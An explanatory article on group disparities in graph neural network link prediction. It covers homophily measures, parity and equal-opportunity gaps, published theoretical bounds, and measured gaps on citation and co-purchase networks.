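# Group disparities in link prediction on attributed graphs: homophily, sensitive attributes and unequal predicted edges

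## Link prediction, node attributes and groups

Link prediction estimates whether two nodes in a network are linked or soon will be. The nodes can be people, scientific articles or products, and the links can be friendships, citations or joint purchases. A model scores each pair of nodes, and social networks and recommender systems use high scores to suggest people to befriend or items to buy. In many networks, the nodes fall into groups and most links connect nodes in the same group. A model trained on such a network usually scores two nodes from the same group higher than two nodes from different groups. Research on group disparities in link prediction studies how large this difference is, what causes it and how to reduce it.

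When the nodes are people, the scores help determine who meets whom. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Dyadic Fairness*, give the example of a social network that mostly suggests users of one's own religion or ethnic group, which increases separation over the years. Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021) point out in *FairDrop* that a minority can also be disadvantaged directly, because fewer of its members get the chance to link to the majority. On a professional network, suggested contacts may lead to work, and Choudhary, Laclau and Largeron (2022), in *A Survey on Fairness for Machine Learning on Graphs*, describe a hypothetical woman whose five suggested contacts include only one man. These examples explain the concern but don't measure harm. Many of the experiments use networks of articles or products and treat the item's category as the sensitive attribute, a choice that is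 open to objection.

### From a graph to a link score

A graph is a set of nodes and the links between them. For $n$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $n \times n$ table with $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ have a link and $A_{ij}=0$ if they don't. An attributed graph also has a row of numbers $x_i$ for each node, called its attributes or features. If the nodes are articles, $x_i$ might have one entry per vocabulary word, with a 1 for each word in the article's description. Each node also has a group label $s_i$, called its sensitive attribute, which may or may not be among the features.

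The standard model comes from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, who tried it on citation networks and found that node features improved its predictions considerably. It has two parts. The first is a graph neural network (GNN), which builds a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. In the simplest version, one layer computes

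$$h_i=\rho\Big(W\,\frac{1}{|\Gamma(i)|}\sum_{j\in\Gamma(i)}x_j\Big),$$

where $\Gamma(i)$ contains node $i$ and all its neighbours. So the layer takes the average of the features in the neighbourhood, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$ that training adjusts, and applies a simple non-linear function $\rho$. A second layer would repeat the operation on the results of the first, which brings in neighbours of neighbours.

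The second part turns two representations into a score:

$$g(i,j)=\sigma(h_i^\top h_j).$$

The inner product $h_i^\top h_j$ multiplies the two representations entry by entry and sums the results, so it is large when both nodes have large values in the same places. The function $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1, which is used as the predicted probability of a link. Since $g(i,j)=g(j,i)$, the model's predictions cannot show which of two articles cites the other.

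Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) weights each neighbour's contribution by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ rather than equally, where $d_i$ is the number of links of node $i$. A neighbour with very many links therefore counts for less. The word "variational" in their title refers to a further step: the network outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the model draws the representation from it. Li and colleagues use plain averaging in their mathematics and the variational model in their experiments.

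Researchers train such a model by hiding some of the links and adjusting $W$ until the remaining links score high and unlinked pairs score low. For instance, in *FairWire*, Kose and Shen (2024) train a one-layer GCN on 80% of the links, use 10% to choose settings and test on the last 10%, repeating this for five random splits.

Neither formula uses the label $s_i$, but group membership can still affect the scores through $A$ and through $X$, the table of all the features. A graph of six articles shows how. Articles 1, 2 and 3 belong to category A, and 4, 5 and 6 to category B. The links are 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6, so only 3–4 crosses between the categories. Each article contains one of two words. The first occurs in articles 1, 2 and 4, and the second in 3, 5 and 6.

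We can leave out $W$, $\rho$ and $\sigma$ because the inner products will lie between 0 and 1 anyway. Without any averaging, a pair scores 1 if its articles share a word and 0 otherwise. Two of the six within-group pairs share a word, and four of the nine cross-group pairs do, so the words alone give cross-group pairs a slightly higher average score (0.44) than within-group pairs (0.33).

Now average over neighbourhoods. Article 1 has neighbours 2 and 3, and two of these three articles contain the first word, so its representation is $(2/3, 1/3)$. Article 2 gets the same. Article 3 ends at $(3/4, 1/4)$, articles 4 and 5 both at $(1/3, 2/3)$, and article 6 at $(0, 1)$. The score for 1–3 is then $\frac23\cdot\frac34+\frac13\cdot\frac14=\frac{7}{12}$, or 0.58. The other pairs go the same way:

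| Pairs | Type | Link? | Score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 4–5 | within-group | yes | 0.56 |
| 1–3, 2–3 | within-group | yes | 0.58 |
| 5–6 | within-group | yes | 0.67 |
| 4–6 | within-group | no | 0.67 |
| 3–4 | cross-group | yes | 0.42 |
| 1–4, 1–5, 2–4, 2–5 | cross-group | no | 0.44 |
| 3–5 | cross-group | no | 0.42 |
| 1–6, 2–6 | cross-group | no | 0.33 |
| 3–6 | cross-group | no | 0.25 |

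Every within-group pair now scores above every cross-group pair. Averaging has made the word features of article 3, which contains the second word, more like those of its neighbours, and it has done the same for article 4. The numbers are only an illustration, and with other words or links the averaging could have narrowed the difference.

### Homophily and the four main networks

The example depends on most links being within-group. This pattern, in which nodes that share an attribute are linked to each other more often than expected by chance, is called homophily. Its simplest measure is edge homophily, $h$, the share of links that are within-group. In the six-article graph, $h$ is $5/6$, or about 0.83.

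Edge homophily is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the number and sizes of the groups. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures*, consider two graphs of 100 nodes in which links form at random, regardless of group. If the two groups have 50 nodes each, expected edge homophily is 0.50. If one group has 98 nodes and the other 2, it is 0.96.

Assortativity corrects for this. Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, derive it by cutting every link in half and joining the loose ends again at random, which leaves each node with as many links as before. A random end belongs to group $k$ with probability $D_k/2|E|$, where $D_k$ is the total number of link ends in the group and $|E|$ the number of links. The expected share of within-group links is therefore about $e=\sum_k (D_k/2|E|)^2$, and assortativity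 is

$$r=\frac{h-e}{1-e}.$$

The coefficient $r$ equals 1 if every link joins two nodes in the same group and is about 0 if links form independently of the groups. In the six-article graph, category A has 7 of the 12 link ends and category B has 5, so $e=(49+25)/144=0.51$ and $r=(0.83-0.51)/(1-0.51)=0.66$.

Four networks recur throughout the research. In the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, nodes are articles, links are citations and features record which words occur in an article's description. In the co-purchase networks Amazon Photo and Amazon Computers, nodes are products, links connect products that customers often buy together and features record words from product reviews. Each article's category is one of seven machine learning topics in Cora and one of six research fields in Citeseer, according to *Graph Negative Feedback Bias Correction Framework for Adaptive Heterophily Modeling*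 (2026). In the Amazon networks, a product's category is its type of photographic or computer product. The feature counts below are from Kose and Shen, and everything else below is from Mironov and Prokhorenkova.

| Network | Nodes | Links | Features | Categories | Edge homophily | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 1,433 | 7 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,552 | 3,703 | 6 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
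| Amazon Photo | 7,650 | 119,081 | 745 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Amazon Computers | 13,752 | 245,861 | 767 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Papers disagree about some of these figures, mostly because they count or define them differently. Kose and Shen list 10,556 links for Cora because they count each link once in each direction. Their figure for Citeseer, 9,228, is a little more than double the one above, whereas *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2022) has exactly double, 9,104. That paper's "homophily" column gives the share of each node's neighbours in its own category, averaged over nodes. This is 0.83 for Cora, where edge homophily is 0.81.

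All four networks are strongly homophilous by any of these measures. Calculated from the two right-hand columns, the share of links expected within a category by chance is about 17% for Cora, where the actual share is 81%, and about 30% for Amazon Computers. Amazon Computers has ten categories, which would give 10% if they had equal numbers of link ends, so a few categories must hold a large part of the links. This concentration is why the network's assortativity falls further below its edge homophily than Cora's does. The networks differ much more in density, with an average of about 4 links per article in Cora and about 36 per product in Amazon Computers.

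Assortativity is also flawed, because its lowest possible value varies from graph to graph and, at low levels, adding a within-group link can reduce it. Platonov and colleagues prove that the second problem disappears above a threshold that is always below 0.5, so it does not affect these four networks. Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose a replacement, unbiased homophily, which compares expected and observed cross-group links for each pair of groups. The four networks score between 0.85 and 0.93 on this measure and rank in the same order as on the two older measures, so the choice of measure matters little for comparing them.

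### The parity gap and the equal-opportunity gap

Homophily describes the graph. To describe the predictions, researchers need a standard for what equal treatment of pairs would be, and Li and colleagues set one out at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021 under the name dyadic fairness (a dyad is a pair). *Obtaining Dyadic Fairness by Optimal Transport* credits the idea jointly to a 2020 paper by Masrour and colleagues. A model satisfies dyadic fairness if its scores do not depend on whether the two nodes share the sensitive attribute:

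$$\Pr\big(g(i,j)\mid s_i=s_j\big)=\Pr\big(g(i,j)\mid s_i\neq s_j\big).$$

The usual measure of departure from it is the parity gap, which papers call statistical or demographic parity:

$$\Delta_{SP}=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(i,j)\mid s_i=s_j\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[g(i,j)\mid s_i\neq s_j\big]\Big|.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random pairs of nodes. In the six-article graph, the six within-group scores sum to 3.61 and average 0.60. The nine cross-group scores sum to 3.53 and average 0.39, so the parity gap is 0.21.

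A gap of zero is a weaker condition than dyadic fairness, since two sets of scores can have the same average but different spreads. The absolute value also removes the direction of the gap. Before the averaging step, the example had a gap of 0.11 in favour of cross-group pairs, and the formula would give the same value for a gap of 0.11 in favour of same-group pairs. The measure also distinguishes only two classes of pairs. Seven categories give 28 unordered pair types, including pairs within a group, and Dong, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Graph Mining*, describe a stricter criterion that requires the same average score for all of them.

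A more basic objection is that if within-group links are more common, an accurate model should predict more of them. A perfect predictor for the six articles would give 1 to each true link and 0 to every other pair. Its within-group average would be $5/6$ and its cross-group average $1/9$, a parity gap of 0.72, far larger than the crude model's above. The six-article graph exaggerates the conflict between accuracy and parity because it is so dense. In Cora, only about one pair of articles in 700 has a link, and a perfect predictor's gap over all pairs would be below one percentage point.

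The equal-opportunity gap meets the objection by looking only at pairs that truly have a link. With $y_{ij}=1$ for such pairs,

$$\Delta_{EO}=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(i,j)\mid y_{ij}=1,\,s_i=s_j\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[g(i,j)\mid y_{ij}=1,\,s_i\neq s_j\big]\Big|.$$

A perfect predictor has an equal-opportunity gap of zero, however homophilous the graph. In the example, the five true within-group links average 0.59 and the single true cross-group link scores 0.42, so the gap is 0.17. As Choudhary and colleagues note, conditioning on true links also reduces the incentive to close a gap by blindly predicting links between groups. However, it leaves a smaller sample, especially of cross-group links, which are rare in a homophilous network. The comparison in this example depends on only one.

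Both formulas can also be computed from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, and the two versions can give very different numbers. If the model predicts a link wherever the score exceeds 0.5, it predicts links for all six within-group pairs and none of the nine cross-group pairs. The parity gap then rises from 0.21 to 1 and the equal-opportunity gap from 0.17 to 1, although the scores are unchanged. Gaps from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers average the same quantity. Neither version accounts for a pair's position in a ranked list of suggestions, though other measures do.

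Most papers measure accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random true link scores above a random pair without a link, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The six-article graph has six links and nine unlinked pairs, which makes 54 comparisons. The true link scores higher in 43 of them and ties in two, for an AUC of $44/54$, or 0.81. The averaging here included the links under test, which a proper test would hide first. Link 3–4, the only one between the categories, accounts for just over half of the shortfall from a perfect AUC. It scores lower in five of its nine comparisons and ties in another, while each within-group link scores lower or ties in at most one.

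## Mathematical results: how homophily passes into predicted links

In the six-article graph, averaging over neighbours separated the two categories completely. Several papers try to prove that something similar happens in general. Their argument has two steps: a graph neural network gives the groups different average representations, and the inner product turns the distance between those averages into a parity gap. The inner-product step is simple and close to exact. The effect of the graph is harder to determine, because averaging over neighbours usually brings the groups' average representations closer together, and the published bounds are too loose to predict the size of a gap.

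### From group averages to a parity gap

Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average representations of two groups. The average inner product over pairs with one node from each group is $\mu_A^\top\mu_B$, and over pairs inside group A it is $\mu_A^\top\mu_A$. If the groups are equally large, the within-group average therefore exceeds the cross-group average by

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu_A^\top\mu_A+\mu_B^\top\mu_B\big)-\mu_A^\top\mu_B=\tfrac12\,\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2.$$

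This is the parity gap in raw scores, before the function $\sigma$ turns them into probabilities. In the six-article graph, $\mu_A=(0.69, 0.31)$ and $\mu_B=(0.22, 0.78)$, so the formula gives 0.22. The earlier figure was 0.21 because it left out each article's pairing with itself, an omission that matters little in a large graph. For $K$ equally large groups, the raw gap is $K/(K-1)$ times the mean squared distance of the group averages from the overall average. It is zero only if all the group averages are equal; otherwise, within-group pairs score higher on average than cross-group pairs.

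For two groups of any size, Li and colleagues prove an inequality. If no representation is longer than $Q$, then

$$\Delta_{SP}\le Q\,\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|.$$

The proof writes the gap as the inner product of $\mu_B-\mu_A$ with a weighted difference of the two averages. The length of that weighted difference is at most $Q$, so the gap is at most $Q$ times the distance between the averages. If the averages are equal, the raw gap is therefore zero, whatever the sizes of the two groups. In the six-article graph, $Q$ is 1 and the distance is 0.67, so the bound is three times the actual gap.

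### What averaging does to the groups

The theorem of Li and colleagues suggests that averaging usually moves the two groups' mean features closer together, because a node with a cross-group link mixes some of the other group's features into its own. By contrast, *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gives a common explanation of the gap, that averaging makes nodes of the same group more alike and so drives the groups apart.

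An example in the appendix of Li and colleagues' paper has eight nodes in two groups of four, with a single feature that averages 10 in one group and −10 in the other. Although six of the nine links are within-group, one round of averaging reduces the distance between the groups from 20 to 12.3.

The theorem covers any graph with non-negative link weights, two groups and plain averaging. Let $\mu'_A$ and $\mu'_B$ be the group averages after one round. Then

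$$\|\mu'_A-\mu'_B\|\le \max(c_1,c_2)\,\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|+2\sqrt{F}\,\tau,$$

$$c_1=\left|1-\frac{m}{D_{\max}}\left(\frac1{n_A}+\frac1{n_B}\right)\right|,\qquad c_2=\left|1-\frac{b_A}{n_A}-\frac{b_B}{n_B}\right|.$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the group sizes, $m$ is the number of cross-group links, $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the numbers of nodes in each group with at least one such link, and $D_{\max}$ is the size of the largest neighbourhood, counting the node itself. $F$ is the number of features, and $\tau$ is the largest deviation of any node from its group's average in any one feature.

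The proof starts from the share of each node's neighbourhood that belongs to the other group. If all members of a group had the same features, one round of averaging would multiply the distance by 1 minus the sum of the two groups' average shares. The quantities $c_1$ and $c_2$ come from the highest and lowest values this factor can take. In the eight-node example, $c_1=0.7$, $c_2=0.5$ and $\tau=2$, so the bound is $0.7\times20+4=18$, compared with the actual value of 12.3.

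With few cross-group links, the factor is near 1 and most of the difference in features remains. The factor falls as cross-group links are added, but Li and colleagues warn that adding cross-group weight doesn't help indefinitely, because if almost all links cross, each group takes on the other's features and the distance returns. In this analysis, homophily preserves a difference between groups that the features already contain.

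The term with $\tau$ accounts for differences within the groups, and it can outweigh the contraction. In the six-article graph, the distance rose from 0.47 to 0.67, although the contraction factor is 0.81. The one cross-group link joins article 3, which contains the word typical of category B, to article 4, which contains the word typical of category A. Each category therefore received more of its own typical word through the link.

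Averaging usually brings the groups' means closer, but the groups become easier to tell apart because it also reduces the spread within each group, often by more. In the six-article graph, the standard deviation of the first entry falls from 0.47 in both categories to 0.04 in A and 0.16 in B.

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, work out when this happens. They assume two groups, random links and normally distributed features with the same spread in both groups. They measure bias by an upper bound on how much information a representation carries about group membership. Averaging multiplies the distance between the group averages by a factor $\kappa<1$ and divides the variance by $\zeta$, the expected size of a neighbourhood. Bias grows if $\kappa^2\zeta>1$ for both groups.

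For two equally large groups with $d$ links per node and edge homophily $h$, their formulas reduce to approximately

$$\kappa=\frac{d(2h-1)+1}{d+1},\qquad \zeta=d+1.$$

With four links per node and $h=0.8$, averaging reduces the distance between the groups to 68% of its original value, but $\kappa^2\zeta$ is 2.3, so the groups become easier to separate. At $h=0.5$, $\kappa^2\zeta$ is 0.2 and they become much harder to separate. Averaging makes separation easier when $h$ is above about 0.65 with four links per node, as in Cora, or above about 0.57 with 36, as in Amazon Computers. These thresholds are only a guide, because both networks have more than two categories. The derivation also ignores chance differences between nodes in the number of cross-group neighbours, which add spread and would raise both thresholds.

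Spread doesn't enter the formula for the raw parity gap, so one more step is necessary to get from separable groups to unequal scores. The likely step is training. Most of the links that the model must score highly are within-group, and after averaging, group membership is one of the main remaining differences between nodes. A weight matrix $W$ that stretches this difference fits the training links well. This is plausible, but none of the theorems proves it, because they all treat $W$ as given. When Li and colleagues extend their bound to a complete layer, for instance, $W$ appears only through the largest factor $\|W\|$ by which it can lengthen a vector:

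$$\Delta_{SP}\le QL^2\|W\|^2\big(\max(c_1,c_2)\,\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|+2\sqrt F\,\tau\big).$$

The constant $L$ is the greatest steepness of the non-linear function $\rho$.

### Attributes with many values

Article categories take more than two values, and Kose and Shen extend the analysis to any number of groups. Their layer adds up the neighbours' transformed features $c_j=Wx_j$ instead of averaging them. It also allows $A_{ij}$ to be the probability of a link. For a group $k$ with $n_k$ of the $N$ nodes, let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the sum of the adjacency entries inside the group, $p_{\text{out}}$ the sum of the entries leading out of it, and $S$ the sum of all entries in the matrix. Theorem 1 bounds $\delta_k$, the distance between the average representation of the group and that of all other nodes:

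$$\delta_k\le L\big(B\sqrt F\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)+2\sqrt N\,\Delta_z\big),$$

$$\alpha_1=\left|\frac{p_{\text{in}}}{n_k}-\frac{p_{\text{out}}}{N-n_k}\right|,\qquad \alpha_2=\left|\frac{S-p_{\text{in}}-2p_{\text{out}}}{N-n_k}-\frac{p_{\text{out}}}{n_k}\right|.$$

$B$ is the largest absolute value in any $c_j$, and $F$ is now the number of entries in a representation. $\Delta_z$ is the most by which any entry of a node's neighbour sum departs from that entry's average over all nodes. Proposition 1 then turns distances into a parity gap,

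$$\Delta_{SP}\le Q\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\,\delta_k,$$

and Corollary 2 substitutes the theorem into the proposition, so that $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ appear directly in a bound on the gap.

The theorem has three assumptions: the entries of $c_j$ are finite, every node has at least as many links per available partner inside its group as outside it, and the sum of all adjacency entries is much larger than any one node's number of cross-group links. Kose and Shen consider all three natural for real graphs. A homophilous network fits the second assumption on average, but the assumption must hold for every node, and an article that cites only work in another category violates it.

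As an example, suppose a graph has 100 nodes, 20 of them in the group, and adjacency entries that sum to 400, of which 64 lie inside the group and 16 lead out of it. An average member then has $64/20=3.2$ neighbours inside the group and $16/20=0.8$ outside, while an average outsider has $16/80=0.2$ neighbours in the group and $(400-64-32)/80=3.8$ elsewhere. Members therefore have $\alpha_1=3.2-0.2=3$ more neighbours in the group than outsiders do, and $\alpha_2=3.8-0.8=3$ fewer neighbours outside it. These values are realistic, since an average article in Cora has 3.2 links within its category and 0.7 to other categories, according to the link counts of Li and colleagues.

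The two terms are equal here because members and outsiders both have four links on average. If members had more links than outsiders, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ would differ by that surplus, so no choice of $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ that keeps the surplus could make both zero. Summing over neighbours gives groups with more links larger representations, and plain averaging removes this effect.

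Both terms vanish at

$$p_{\text{in}}=S\,\frac{n_k^2}{N^2},\qquad p_{\text{out}}=S\,\frac{n_k(N-n_k)}{N^2},$$

which in the example means 16 entries inside the group and 64 leading out. The optimal ratio of the two is $n_k/(N-n_k)$, here one to four instead of four to one. In terms of links the change is even larger. The matrix lists each within-group link twice in $p_{\text{in}}$ but each cross-group link only once in $p_{\text{out}}$, so the group goes from 32 links inside and 16 out to 8 inside and 64 out.

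Random mixing would produce the same numbers. With five such groups, edge homophily would fall from 0.80 to 0.20, and with $m$ equal groups to $1/m$. As the number of groups grows, parity requires a larger share of cross-group links. Cora's edge homophily would have to fall from 0.81 to roughly 0.17, the level expected by chance. Kose and Shen use $\alpha_1$ to build a training penalty that pushes the predicted links towards the optimal ratio.

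However, the optimal ratio doesn't guarantee parity if there are more than two groups. It compares each group with all the others combined and doesn't account for how links divide among those others. Suppose the 100 nodes form five categories of 20, and each node's features record only its category. The scores below are inner products of neighbour sums, without $W$, $\rho$ or $\sigma$.

| Average links to own category | Average links to the other four categories | $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ | Within-group score | Cross-group score | Raw parity gap |
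|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.2 to each | 3, 3 | 10.4 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 to each | 0, 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 to each of two, none to the other two | 0, 0 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The last row describes categories arranged in a ring, where each links only to itself and its two neighbours. All three assumptions hold and both terms are zero, but a third of the original gap remains. The weak point in the proof is where Kose and Shen infer, from the third assumption, that outsiders always have relatively few links into group $k$. With two groups this follows from the second assumption, but with more groups it can fail, as it does in the ring. Research fields plausibly resemble the ring more than the even mixture, since each field borrows from only some of the others.

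### Degree as a second route

The number of links a node has, its degree, affects scores even within a single group. Subramonian, Sagun and Sun (2023), in *Networked Inequality*, analyse Kipf and Welling's GCN, whose weights of $1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$ they call symmetric normalisation. Repeated application of these weights in a well-connected group drives any starting values towards a pattern proportional to the square root of each node's degree. The representations therefore grow with degree, and for two nodes in the same group the expected score is approximately

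$$C\sqrt{\hat d_i\,\hat d_j}.$$

Here $\hat d_i$ counts only the links of node $i$ inside its own group, and $C$ is the same for all pairs in the group. A pair of researchers with 16 and 9 links in their field would score six times as high as a pair with 4 and 1. Network scientists use the term "preferential attachment" for the tendency of links to go to nodes that are already well connected.

Such scores can disadvantage part of a group. In an invented collaboration network from the paper, men in computer science average three links within the field, while women average 1.25. A recommender based on these scores would suggest men more often, and each accepted suggestion would widen the difference. The parity gap could remain zero, because it compares only within-group pairs with cross-group pairs. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (2025) criticises that division into two classes of pairs more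 generally.

Under the same approximation, if the groups are almost disconnected from each other, a node's representation is roughly $\sqrt{\hat d_i}$ times a vector that depends only on its group. A cross-group score then has the same degree factor as a within-group score, but multiplied by the inner product of two different group vectors instead of one group vector with itself. Large homophilous groups have more nodes with many within-group links, so their members can get higher scores both because their representations are similar and because their degrees are high.

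Subramonian and colleagues derive the result under strong conditions. The groups must have few links between them, and a random walk inside each group must spread out quickly. The derivation also replaces the neural network with a linear approximation, in which each path is active independently and with the same probability for all nodes in a group.

The formal guarantee is weak for ordinary networks, so the argument rests mostly on experiments. A quantity $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 describes how slowly a random walk spreads, and with two layers the error bound includes $\lambda^2$. In a group of 400 nodes, the quantities being approximated are around $1/400$, so $\lambda$ would have to be below 0.05 for the $\lambda^2$ term to be smaller than them. In a random network with four links per node, $\lambda$ is about 0.9.

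Subramonian and colleagues trained GCNs on ten citation, collaboration and online social networks, ten times each, and compared the predicted scores with the theoretical ones for test pairs in the same group. The groups were node classes, such as the topics of articles, the fields of authors and the home countries of a music site's users. Their version of Cora, with 19,793 articles and 70 topics, is much larger than the usual one. With four-layer models, the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.94 on nine of the networks. The table lists 0.08 for the tenth, a collaboration network of physicists, but this may be a misprint, since the network's prediction error is among the smaller ones.

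These correlations somewhat overstate the theory's accuracy, because the constant $C$ contains a factor that Subramonian and colleagues fitted separately for each group to the same scores they used to test the theory. When they replaced the inner product with a small neural network that scores pairs, correlations ranged from 0.37 on CiteSeer to 0.83 on Cora. The theory did worst for pairs with few links or dissimilar features, and for the highest scores. It cannot produce negative scores for nodes of the same group, but the trained models sometimes did, so the scores evidently depend on features as well as degree.

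Plain averaging should avoid the problem because, under similar assumptions, it gives all pairs in a group about the same expected score, regardless of degree. This prediction matched the individual scores only moderately, and its error bound grows with the ratio of the largest degree to the smallest.

A further comparison gives some support. It used three networks where each group contained two subgroups, such as American and Chinese papers within database research, and measured the difference between the average scores of links involving each subgroup. Plain averaging gave a smaller difference on all three: 0.090 instead of 0.145 for the papers, 0.015 instead of 0.045 for clients of a German bank, and 0.000 instead of 0.013 for basketball players. But it also gave a lower AUC each time, and a model with almost no predictive power will have small disparities too. This matters most for the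 basketball players, where the AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.58, not far above guessing.

### How much the bounds establish

Apart from the exact formula for equal groups, the results on parity are upper bounds. A small bound guarantees a small gap, but the gap can be zero even when the bound is large. Zhu and colleagues overlook this when they call minimising the distance between groups "equivalent" to minimising the parity gap in node classification. Their inequality only bounds the gap from above, and it adds a term equal to more than 10 times the largest deviation of any node's features.

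A lower bound would support the stronger claim that homophily forces a gap. Li and colleagues give one for the distance after averaging, $\min(c_1,c_2)$ times the largest difference in any feature, minus $2\tau$, but it fails in some graphs. One counterexample has two linked nodes, one from each group, and a separate set of four nodes, two from each group, all linked to each other. If features are constant within each group, every neighbourhood is half A and half B, so one round of averaging makes all six representations identical and the distance zero. The formula puts that distance at no less than a sixth of the original difference. The counterexample does not affect the upper bound.

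The upper bound has a different weakness, which is serious for citation networks. It is almost always larger than the greatest possible distance. Word features are all 0 or 1, so two averages differ by at most 1 in each of $F$ entries and are at most $\sqrt F$ apart. But $\tau$ exceeds 0.5 if any article contains a word that occurs in fewer than half of the articles in its category, and the term $2\sqrt F\,\tau$ alone is then greater than $\sqrt F$. Almost any vocabulary contains such words. In the six-article graph, the bound is 2.28, although the distance cannot exceed 1.41 and is actually 0.67.

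The bound of Kose and Shen has a similar problem in the term $2\sqrt N\,\Delta_z$. By the definition of $\Delta_z$, every node's neighbour sum lies within $\sqrt F\,\Delta_z$ of the overall average, so after applying $\rho$, two group averages can differ by at most $2L\sqrt F\,\Delta_z$. Representations normally have far fewer entries ($F$) than the graph has nodes ($N$), so $2L\sqrt N\,\Delta_z$ is a valid bound even without the terms in $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. The theorem therefore holds for the ring of categories, but it doesn't show that reducing $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ reduces the gap. In *FairProp*, Kariotakis and Konar (2026) criticise the same square-root factor in a related bound by Kose and Shen for node classification, which becomes looser as the graph grows.

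Kariotakis and Konar also point out that both link-prediction bounds concern the raw score, whereas experiments measure the gap in predicted probabilities, after $\sigma$ is applied. Suppose every node in group A has the representation 1, and in group B, which is equally large, half have 0 and half have 2. The average raw score is then 1 for both within-group and cross-group pairs, so the raw gap is zero. After $\sigma$, the average probability is 0.676 for within-group pairs and 0.690 for cross-group pairs. Equal group averages do not guarantee equal average probabilities here because $\sigma$ is curved and the groups have different spreads. The function $\rho$ inside the network can have the same effect, which the extension of Li and colleagues' bound to a complete layer does not account for.

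The bound of Kariotakis and Konar takes the spread into account. For two equally large groups it is

$$\Delta_{SP}\le\frac Q2\big(\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|+s_A+s_B\big),$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the root-mean-square distances of nodes from their group's average. It applies to the quantity that researchers actually report, but it isn't necessarily informative. In the example just given, the bound is 1, the largest difference that two probabilities can have, and the true gap is 0.014.

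The bounds are loose, and they also reflect little of what the node features contain. In the 100-node graph with $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=3$, if each node has a single transformed feature that is 1 for group members and −1 for everyone else, the neighbour sums average 2.4 for members and −3.6 for outsiders. The distance between these averages is 6, exactly $\alpha_1+\alpha_2$. If the feature is 1 for every node, both averages are 4 and the distance is zero. The links and $B$ are the same in both cases. Where a network falls between these extremes depends on how much its features encode the category.

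The words in an article are strong evidence of its category, so a model that ignored citations would probably still favour pairs from the same category. *Towards Fair Graph Prompting* (2025) gives a bound for predictions about single nodes, with separate parts for bias already in the features and for its amplification through the graph. The link-prediction bounds of Li and colleagues include the initial distance between the groups' features, but those of Kose and Shen account for the features only through their largest value.

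Direct tests of how tight the bounds are remain missing. Neither Li and colleagues nor Kose and Shen compare a computed bound with the measured gap in their main results. A commentary on Li and colleagues' paper, published on the ICLR blog track, praises the proof and raises the question of how tight the bounds are on real data. The bounds also reduce a graph's structure to a few totals. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) varies other structural properties in generated graphs, and *k-hop Fairness* (2026) separates pairs by their distance in the network, which these totals do not include.

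## Measured gaps in citation and co-purchase networks

The bounds don't determine the size of the gap, so Kose and Shen measured it on all four networks, using the one-layer GCN and the five random splits described earlier. They trained each model for 1,000 passes over the data and chose the learning rate, the length of the representations and one other setting by performance on the validation links. The table shows averages and standard deviations over the five splits, with gaps in percentage points. The last column follows from each network's size and edge homophily.

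| Network | AUC (%) | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap | Cross-category links per test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 94.4 | 27.0 ± 1.4 | 9.1 ± 1.4 | about 100 |
| Citeseer | 96.2 | 27.4 ± 1.2 | 7.4 ± 1.3 | about 120 |
| Amazon Photo | 97.0 | 32.7 ± 1.0 | 8.0 ± 0.5 | about 2,000 |
| Amazon Computers | 96.1 | 23.7 ± 0.8 | 5.5 ± 0.8 | about 5,400 |

The models rank links very well, and their average scores differ widely between within-category and cross-category pairs. Because these networks are so homophilous, the within-category average is almost certainly higher. Among true links alone, the difference shrinks to between a fifth and a third of the parity gap.

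On the citation networks, the equal-opportunity gap is imprecise because it depends on about a hundred cross-category links in each split. In a separate experiment with one test set, Kose and Shen's untreated model had equal-opportunity gaps of 11.5 points on Cora and 9.5 on Citeseer, each more than two points above the average in the table. A difference of one or two points between methods on these networks therefore means little.

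The parity gaps don't follow edge homophily closely. Citeseer is the least homophilous of the four networks but has the second-largest gap, and four networks are too few to show why.

### Larger and smaller figures in other papers

Spinelli and colleagues also measured much larger gaps in untreated models. They trained a two-layer GCN and a two-layer graph attention network (GAT), in which training also determines how much weight each neighbour gets, and averaged the results over ten runs. They used a variant of Cora with 2,810 articles, a reduced Citeseer with 2,110, and PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 articles in three categories.

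They report an equalized-odds gap instead of the equal-opportunity gap. This is the larger of two differences between within-category and cross-category pairs, one in the share of true links the model accepts and the other in the share of non-links it wrongly accepts.

| Network | Model | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora variant | GCN | 53.5 ± 2.4 | 34.8 ± 5.0 |
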